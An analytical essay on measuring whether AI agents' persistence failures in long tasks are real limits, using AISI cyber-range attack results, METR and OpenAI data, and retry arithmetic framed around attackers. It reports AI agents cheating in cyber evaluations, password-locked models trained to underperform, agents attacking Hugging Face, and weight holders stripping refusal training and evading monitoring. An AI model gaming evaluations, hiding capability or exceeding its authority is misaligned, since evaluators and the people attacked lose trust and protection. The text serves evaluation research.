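A skilled group can write tests, restart a stuck run and change the instructions when a mistake recurs, much as Sumner did during the port of Bun. Software can also do some of the monitoring. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare each agent's successive answers and end the run after three equivalent ones in a row. This keeps a loop from using up the budget, but someone in the group would still have to recognise a plausible wrong answer.

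Someone who holds the weights can change the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discusses this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models anyone can download with models that companies keep private. Holders of the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and they can run copies where the developer can't monitor them. They could also train the model not to give up, and after that the fix would add no cost per run. But such training may change less than they hope. When Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small model to stop abandoning long puzzles, it mostly produced long wrong answers instead.

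METR's protocol focuses mainly on agents that work without human help, since it targets systems that could complete harmful tasks without people being the bottleneck. A person may still have stolen the weights, trained the model and started it, and everything that person can do in advance counts as part of the system. For example, a repetition detector keeps working after its builder has left, and a little training beforehand could remove the habit of waiting for approval. But nobody will be there to notice if the agent loses track of its goal days into the run. An evaluator should therefore discount only failures that someone could have prevented before the start.

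### Trying again

Persistence failures matter less to someone who can afford many attempts. A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, gives an idea of how much less. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that attempts are independent, and that each failed attempt ends the whole effort with probability d, perhaps because a defender notices it. The probability of eventual success, S, is the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of failing, being able to continue and succeeding later:

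S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S.

Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

Suppose an engineer stops an agent from giving up, which raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 0.05 to 0.10. If d, the chance that a failed attempt prevents another, is 0.01, eventual success rises from 84 to 92 per cent. If d is 0.5, it rises from 10 to 18 per cent. How an evaluator classifies the failure decides whether p is 0.05 or 0.10, but the difference between these two values of d affects eventual success much more.

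The repair also lowers the cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular, an AI security company. It is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, which in the formula equals the cost of one attempt divided by p, whatever the value of d. AISI puts the cost of a long run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. At that price, the repair would cut the cost per success from $1,700 to $850. An actor with little money may care more about this saving than about the rise from 84 to 92 per cent.

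All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. An average success rate of 5 per cent could mean that the agent has a 5 per cent chance against every target, or that it has a 50 per cent chance against one target in ten and no chance against the rest. With d at 0.01, someone who picked a target at random would eventually succeed 84 per cent of the time in the first case, but only about 10 per cent of the time in the second.

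A systematic failure recurs on every retry. If a model always assumes that goods have arrived by the morning of their delivery date, as several did in *Vending-Bench*, a fresh run will start with the same assumption. This complicates the case for discounting such failures. METR counts recurring, one-directional habits as spurious, but retrying is least likely to remove them, while the unsystematic misjudgements that METR classes as real may disappear on the next attempt. Someone who can identify the habit and change the prompt can fix it easily, but someone who can only restart the agent may be unable to.

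McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five attempts per task under each set of conditions. They measured its "reach", the share of tasks it solved at least twice, and its "reliability", how often it solved the tasks within its reach. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks and greater reliability on five. Retries can make up for low reliability, but they add little when a task is beyond the model's reach.

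### A simulated attack from start to finish

Counts of loops and early exits don't show whether an agent can still complete a long task. AISI has tested this with The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network in which the agent has to carry out a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
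|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not given | 6 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. Each version of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts, so the difference between them could be luck. However, the later version also finished a second range, built around industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version had never finished that range.

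The figures for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both open-weight models, come from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The assessment was published in July and updated in August (CAISI, 2026). By then, the leading US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, and the most capable finished six or seven out of ten attempts.

An agent that always looped or gave up could not have finished 32 steps, so the completed attempts are good evidence that some models can sustain a task of this length without help. The unfinished attempts are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says that such records alone can't show whether a model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Someone who held the weights would need to know which of these the model lacked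 before deciding what to train.

The practical difference between the models' success rates depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. If each attempt had the same chance of success as in the test and d were 0.01, the formula would give eventual success rates of 92 per cent for Kimi K3, 98 per cent for the first version of Mythos Preview and 99 per cent for the later one. With d at 0.5, the rates would be 18, 46 and 75 per cent. An attacker who could fail unnoticed would have little reason other than cost to prefer Mythos, while one who might lose everything on a failed attempt would have a strong reason.

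We can't determine d from the range because it has no active defenders and doesn't penalize the agent for actions that would set off an alarm. A defended network would probably lower p as well. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a finished attempt may not always reflect the skills the range was meant to test.

The institutes also sometimes tested a different system from the one the public can use. They switched off the private US models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Those results therefore apply to someone who has a version without safeguards or has found a way around them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so its result is a better guide to what an ordinary user could get.

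### How long the agent may work

No model finished the range on fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who ended each run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, even for agents that were still advancing and had not given up or looped. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on this range and an industrial one. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of levelling off.

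Larger budgets also change results on shorter security tasks. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time went from roughly 2 hours to 14. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, AISI found that models needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve about 8 per cent of the tasks. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so most attackers could afford more tokens than a test with a small budget allows.

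The ability to use so many tokens is evidence about persistence. AISI and Irregular say that, until recently, extra budget rarely helped, because many models lost track of where they were, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. GPT-4o, which gained less from a larger budget than people did, fits this description. The models released since November 2025 productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Better scaffolds may explain some of the change, since AISI's agents could compact their context, but they can't explain all of it, because newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold.

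A larger budget doesn't make every run succeed. Irregular and AISI found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts have time to finish, and later rises, because the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal error or can't solve the problem. A skilled group could stop runs near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and restart, but an unattended agent would have to recognise for itself that its run could no longer succeed.

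METR's example protocol sets a larger budget than AISI's tests, at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If an expert charged $100 an hour (an invented figure), the 20 hours of work in the range would cost $2,000, so the budget would be at least $4,000, enough for about 47 attempts at $85 each. AISI's ten attempts are enough to estimate a success rate, but someone with a modest budget could make many more.

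The benefit of extra work also depends on whether the agent can tell when it has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers in a run, with or without feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated answers added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software and can run the code, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. An attacker often gets similar feedback from the target, because a break-in attempt either works or fails, but a person who asks an agent for a medical opinion usually gets no such feedback.

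How to score a run that produces several answers depends on who will use the agent. McFadyen and colleagues mostly counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, which suits a group that can test every answer. A user who sees only one answer will do worse. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was steepest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

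Spreading the same number of tokens over several fresh attempts worked best on tasks that needed no tools or lasting environment, and least well on tasks such as software repair, where each step builds on the state left by earlier ones. Restarting is therefore only a partial substitute for persistence, and it works less well on the tasks where agents most need to persist.

### How much help agents get in practice

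The range results come from agents that worked alone in an environment built for the test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has some of the best evidence on ordinary work. It describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says agents still need significant steering, especially on more complex tasks.

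This supports the view that persistence failures limit deployed agents, but the figure is an imprecise measure of them. OpenAI used another agent to classify the sessions and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The figure may overstate how often agents need rescuing, because an intervention might only be a researcher changing the plan, and people watching an agent may step in when it would have recovered by itself. However, the figure covers only tasks that succeeded, so it leaves out any that failed because nobody stepped in.

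OpenAI's researchers are close to the skilled group in the table, and they don't watch their agents all the time. By mid-August 2026, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. At that ratio, one person can correct several agents if each needs help only now and then. The interventions take some of the group's attention but evidently don't stop it from getting work done. Without these interventions, an unknown share of the successful tasks would have failed.

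There is also evidence that agents can sometimes keep working for a long time without such help. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together for three days, according to OpenAI's August incident report. A group may be less vulnerable to persistence failures than a single agent, because one member can continue when another stops. But a single incident doesn't give a success rate, and people are much more likely to hear about agents that kept going than about those that gave up.

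### What each side has to concede

Kimi K3 failed to finish nine of its ten attempts at the range. Suppose that it gave up in all nine, and that a short reminder would have kept it going each time.

If the question is what this agent would do on a single attempt with nobody watching, even people who discount such failures have to accept a success rate of about one in ten. A reminder could help only if someone had written it before the attempt began. Anyone who assumes this has to say who would have written it and why that person would have known what to write. They also can't assume that an ordinary user could apply remedies that take a skilled supervisor.

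If the question is what a skilled group could do with the model, people who count the failures as real limits have to concede much more. The group could add the reminder. Even without it, one success in ten may be enough if failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed. Kimi K3 may still lack something that a long task requires, but the group might succeed anyway, so an evaluator would be wrong to report the unaided success rate as the limit of the danger.

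Even after specifying the system, the two sides may still disagree about the facts. A reminder might have kept the agent working without getting it past the step where it stopped. The nine attempts might all have failed for the same reason, in which case a hundred more would add little. The same questions matter little to someone who will use the agent exactly as it comes and needs it to succeed at the first attempt, but they matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because it can't choose who will run the model or take the weights back if it has guessed wrong.

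## Tests that could settle the attribution

Finding out whether a reminder would have got Kimi K3 past the step where it stopped requires adding the reminder and running the agent again. The transcripts can't answer this because they only record what the agent did under one set of conditions, and the dispute over persistence failures is about what the same model would have done under different conditions.

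Evaluators still need to read transcripts, because they can't choose a sensible change without knowing how the runs failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes four rules for this. Reviewers should decide beforehand what they want to establish. They should check that the logs are complete, including the agent's instructions and the outcome of each run. They should write a decision procedure for each label and compare its results with human judgements on transcripts not used to write it. Finally, they should count how often the behaviour occurs in successful runs as well as failed ones, and make no causal claims without an experiment.

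The last rule matters most for persistence failures. If an agent submits unchecked work in 80 per cent of its failed runs but also in 75 per cent of its successful ones, the first figure is only weak evidence that the habit causes failure. A real example comes from MAST, a list of 14 ways in which groups of cooperating agents fail. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that MAST's creators found verification failures to be frequent in successful runs too.

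Kirgis and colleagues tried their rules on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle customers' requests for a simulated airline. They concluded that 25 of its 50 tasks were flawed. In some, the expected answer broke the airline's policy, while others had ambiguous instructions or errors in the database or grading. The score was the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed five times in a row. When they left out the flawed tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

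If every task had equal weight, these figures imply that the agents averaged only 1.6 per cent on the flawed tasks. A low average is unsurprising because the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. The review is good evidence that the original score was misleading, but nobody reran the agents on repaired versions of the 25 tasks, and some agents might have failed those too.

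### How well reviewers agree

Three people who independently used MAST to label 15 runs agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a later study that used the same list, reports that MAST's original language-model annotator matched the experts' labels with 94 per cent accuracy (a kappa of 0.77). The later study also had people check a language model's labels for 40 runs, and they agreed on the main failure in 87.5 per cent of them.

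Agreement is lower for some other judgements. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged "grounding", which fails when, for instance, an agent assumes without checking that two things correspond. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two reviewers, was 0.398. Kirgis and colleagues compared four lists of flawed airline tasks: their own, one by researchers at Amazon, and two by language models. Any two lists agreed on 70 to 82 per cent of the tasks, which corresponds to kappas of about 0.41 to 0.64. An evaluator who discarded every task that GPT-5 flagged would have removed 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues considered flawed.

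Giving up can be hard to label even in a short answer. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes an agent that said its tools could not determine the country in question. One language model labelled this reply an empty answer, and another labelled it a factual error. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models struggled to judge whether a later response had repaired an earlier mistake. A reviewer has to know this before blaming the mistake for the failure.

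The cause of a failure is the label evaluators most need, and also the least certain. The Who&When dataset marks the decisive error in each failed run, defined as the step where a correct action would have led to success. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 of these runs and doubted the label in 14. In some, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own mistakes. In seven, the researchers could find no clear error at the marked step. More careful reading would only partly resolve these doubts, because the definition depends on how a run that never took place would have ended.

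### Continuing from a saved point

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in the agent's history should test the claim by saving a run partway through, changing only the suspected part of the history and letting the agent continue. Few researchers have done this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a saved run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

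Restoring a run exactly is difficult because a saved state can omit details that affect what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment. At a tool failure rate of 5 per cent, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases, and at 20 per cent they differed in 20. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Five restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have exposed the problem.

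Restoring that position removed every difference. The final scores had been the same even before this fix, and it is unclear how much such differences would affect an agent with a real model. Either way, the experimenter can control for them with little effort by also restoring some copies without changing anything and comparing these with the original. Each condition needs several continuations because a model may choose differently each time.

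### Seven changes to a failed run

Suppose an agent has to move a shop's records into a new database and update the programs that use them. After 120 steps, with a third of its budget left, it declares the job impossible and stops. An evaluator could test the possible causes by making one change at a time to copies of the saved run. The evaluator should repair bugs first, because a broken tool makes the other results hard to interpret.

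| Change | Expected result if the failure is fixable | Expected result if it is a real limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repair bugs in the task or tools | The agent finishes | It still stops or loops |
| Extend the budget | It uses the extra tokens to make progress | It loops, or stops with budget left |
| Restate the goal | It resumes and stays on course | It resumes but soon drifts again |
| Supply a correct progress summary | It finishes, and a summary it wrote itself works nearly as well | It needs someone else's summary, or loses track again |
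| Provide a verifier | It finds and repairs the fault | It learns that the work is wrong but can't repair it |
| Patch the mistake | It finishes | It soon makes another serious mistake |
| Fine-tune the model on other tasks | It persists and solves more unseen tasks | It persists but solves no more |

Each change can help for reasons other than the one under test. Even repairing a bug may do part of the agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues mention that researchers at Transluce, which makes software for analysing transcripts, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10 per cent by installing missing Python packages. Most people would call the missing packages a bug, but if an agent could have installed them itself and didn't try, one could also say that it gave up. The evaluator could ask a few people to attempt the task in the unrepaired environment and see whether they get past the obstacle.

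A larger budget gives an agent more chances to succeed by luck, so the fair comparison is with fresh runs that use the same total number of tokens. In the database example, the agent stopped with tokens left, so a larger budget would help only if the agent had judged that too few remained to finish the job.

When a reminder of the goal arrives just after an agent goes wrong, the agent may infer that someone has noticed a problem. Sending the reminder at fixed intervals removes this hint. A second group of runs could receive an irrelevant message of the same length to check whether any interruption would have helped. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend this kind of placebo for tests of an agent's history.

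A progress summary corrects the agent's facts, shortens its context and removes earlier mistakes that it might copy. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a way to study such changes separately. The method keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits what the model sees at one decision, and compares samples of its next action with and without the edit. An evaluator could use it to compare a correct summary with an equally short one that omits the facts the agent needs. If only the correct summary helps, shortening the context was not enough to improve the agent's choice.

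If the agent finishes the task after a human gives it a summary of what remains, both sides could cite the result. It would show that the agent could do the remaining work, but also that someone else had to keep track of it. It would be more useful to compare that summary with one the agent writes itself. If the agent's own summary works nearly as well, a scaffold can fix the problem without human help.

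The summary must also match the state of the work. If the agent has already corrupted half the dates in the new database, a summary that describes them as correct will mislead it. A better summary would not repair errors already in the work, however. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which agents repair several bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when the researchers first reset the code to a correct version, but only 36.5 per cent when the agents inherited the code left by earlier repairs.

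A verifier can give away the answer. If a password has 100 equally plausible values and the agent may test 50, it will find the password half the time by guessing alone. The evaluator can limit the number of checks and at first report only pass or fail. If the agent makes no progress, the evaluator can add an error message, and then the location of the fault. The amount of information the agent needs roughly measures how much it depends on the verifier.

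Patching has a similar problem, because the person who chooses the correction knows that the run failed. METR reduced this by resampling GPT-4o's own actions. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model feedback about the failure and had it propose three replacements for each step. It counted a run as repaired if any replacement led to success, and by that measure repaired 42.7 per cent of 1,299 failures.

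That rule is lenient because it gives a ten-step run 30 chances to succeed. If each continuation had a 2 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, and the chances were independent, 45 per cent of such runs would seem repaired. On three of their four benchmarks, Bonagiri and colleagues also predicted the outcome of each replacement instead of carrying out the replacement.

Ma and colleagues tested their changes by editing the plans and instructions in failed runs and letting the agents continue. This turned 18 to 28 per cent of failed attempts into successes on two sets of tasks and 49 per cent on a third. It also confirmed or ruled out between 30 and 60 per cent of their guesses about the cause, leaving the rest undecided. They found that several different changes could each rescue the same run, so a successful change identifies one way to avoid the failure, which may not be the only one.

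Fine-tuning on other tasks may teach the model new skills along with persistence, though it doesn't reveal the solution to this task. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can train a comparison model on the same kinds of task without selecting for persistence, much as Igbinedion and colleagues did in their puzzle experiment. If both models improve equally, persistence probably didn't cause the improvement.

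### Testing a fix on new tasks

A fix that makes one run succeed may have worked by luck or may suit only that task. Evaluators should therefore choose fixes on the development set and measure them on the test set. The test set should include some tasks that the agent already solves and some that it ought to abandon. Otherwise evaluators won't notice if an instruction to persist makes the agent spoil finished work or waste its budget on hopeless problems.

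The evaluator also needs to compare the fix with plain resampling, which means running the agent again unchanged. If an agent succeeds at a task in 40 per cent of attempts, about 40 per cent of its failed runs will succeed when repeated from the start, so even a useless patch would appear to fix them.

The comparison should include other simple methods. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Bonagiri and colleagues' method repaired 41.2 per cent of failures. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, repaired 80.3 per cent, though it made larger changes and did worse than their method on the other three benchmarks.

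A low starting score can also make a repair look better than it is. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method repaired 52.4 per cent of failures and raised accuracy from 75.0 to 88.1 per cent. The same model scored 88.1 per cent when it answered in one pass without the method. The researchers attribute the lower starting score to the method's requirement that the agent write its work in a structured format, so the repairs made up for a loss that the method itself had caused.

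### When nobody finds a fix

A fix that passes these tests proves that some system built on the model can do that kind of task, no matter how much of the reasoning is built into the fix. Failing to find such a fix proves much less, because another team might have found one.

An unsuccessful search for a fix is stronger evidence that none exists if the team was likely to find one. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a failure is fixable. If the team would find an existing fix 70 per cent of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that probability to 23 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance of finding it, the probability falls only to 41 per cent.

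METR's elicitation guidelines suggest testing how well a team can draw out a model's abilities by using a "password-locked" model, which is trained to act less capable than it is unless the prompt contains a password. For persistence failures, trainers could start with an agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks and teach it to give up early, so that it completes only 10 without the password. A second team, without the password, then tries to improve the agent by its usual methods. If the agent returns to 55, the team has recovered 45 of the 50 lost tasks. If it reaches only 20, the team's failure to fix another model is very weak evidence that the other model's limit is real.

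Good results on a locked model are less conclusive than bad ones. The trainers added the lock recently and on purpose, and a few examples may be enough to remove it. A habit that formed over months of ordinary training could be much harder to remove. The locked model also has a hidden ability by design, while a real model that gives up may have none. METR did not make the test a strict requirement.

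Fine-tuning can also test whether prompts and scaffolds have brought out what a model can do. If fine-tuning on 20 worked examples raises an agent's score far above the best result from prompting, the prompting was probably weak and the model probably had most of the ability already, since it could learn little from so few examples. If the score instead rises slowly over thousands of examples, the model is more likely to be learning something new. Neither pattern is decisive, because a few examples can also reveal a trick that works throughout the test.

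METR's guidelines also propose checking the evaluators' predictions later. Another team could try to beat their score, or the evaluators could compare their estimate with what agents built on the model go on to achieve. These checks would come too late to inform the original release decision, but they would gradually show whose judgements about fixable failures are reliable.

### How many GPT-4o failures a patch might recover

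In METR's GPT-4o data, using a measured repair rate lowers the estimated share of failures that could be recovered from 51 to 21 per cent. The higher estimate counts all 78 spurious failures, out of 152 failures in total, as successes. The lower one applies the rate of four in ten from METR's patching experiment, at which patching the 78 would recover about 31 runs (31.2 before rounding).

Four successes in ten is also a very imprecise measurement. The exact 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate runs from about 12 to 74 per cent, or roughly 10 to 58 recovered runs. The result is therefore compatible with recovering anywhere from one failure in sixteen to more than a third of them.

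Even this range is too narrow, because it treats ten selected runs with one type of mistake as a random sample of the 78. Other spurious failures could be harder or easier to repair. Runs on the same task also tend to succeed or fail together, so ten runs on five tasks contain less information than ten on separate tasks.

A control group of ten would not have helped much. Suppose METR had also continued the same ten runs without the patch and all ten had failed. If the patch had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 9 per cent of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 20 to 40 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an evaluator would need just over 80 runs in each group. METR had 78 spurious failures, so patching all of them and continuing an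 unpatched copy of each would have nearly reached that sample size.

### Reporting three scores

Evaluators could report the unmodified score, the score after tested fixes, and an upper estimate with its assumptions. The table gives an invented example in which an agent makes 1,000 runs on unseen tasks.

| Score | Successful runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 40% | The agent as it stood before the evaluators added any fixes |
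| After tested fixes | 52% | New runs with fixes that the evaluators chose on other tasks |
| Upper estimate | 63% | An allowance for further failures that look fixable |

The evaluators should report the resampling result next to the second score. If extra attempts without the fixes would have raised success to 46 per cent at the same cost, the fixes account for only 6 of the 12 points gained. The evaluators should also state how many runs succeeded without the fixes but failed with them.

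The upper estimate starts from the 480 runs that still failed after the fixes. Suppose reviewers classify 200 of them as spurious. The evaluators patch a random 50 of these, and 20 then succeed. The 95 per cent interval for the repair rate runs from about 26 to 55 per cent. Applying the upper end to all 200 adds 110 successes to the existing 520, which gives a success rate of 63 per cent, compared with 72 per cent if all 200 were counted as successes.

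The upper estimate may be too low, because it assumes that nobody can fix the 280 failures that reviewers classified as real. A team with more time or permission to retrain the model might fix them. The evaluators should therefore publish how well the reviewers agreed, what each patch supplied and how the team performed on a locked model.

For GPT-4o, METR published an unmodified score and much of what is needed for an upper estimate. It did not publish a score after tested fixes, because it never built the correction into an agent and tested it on new tasks.
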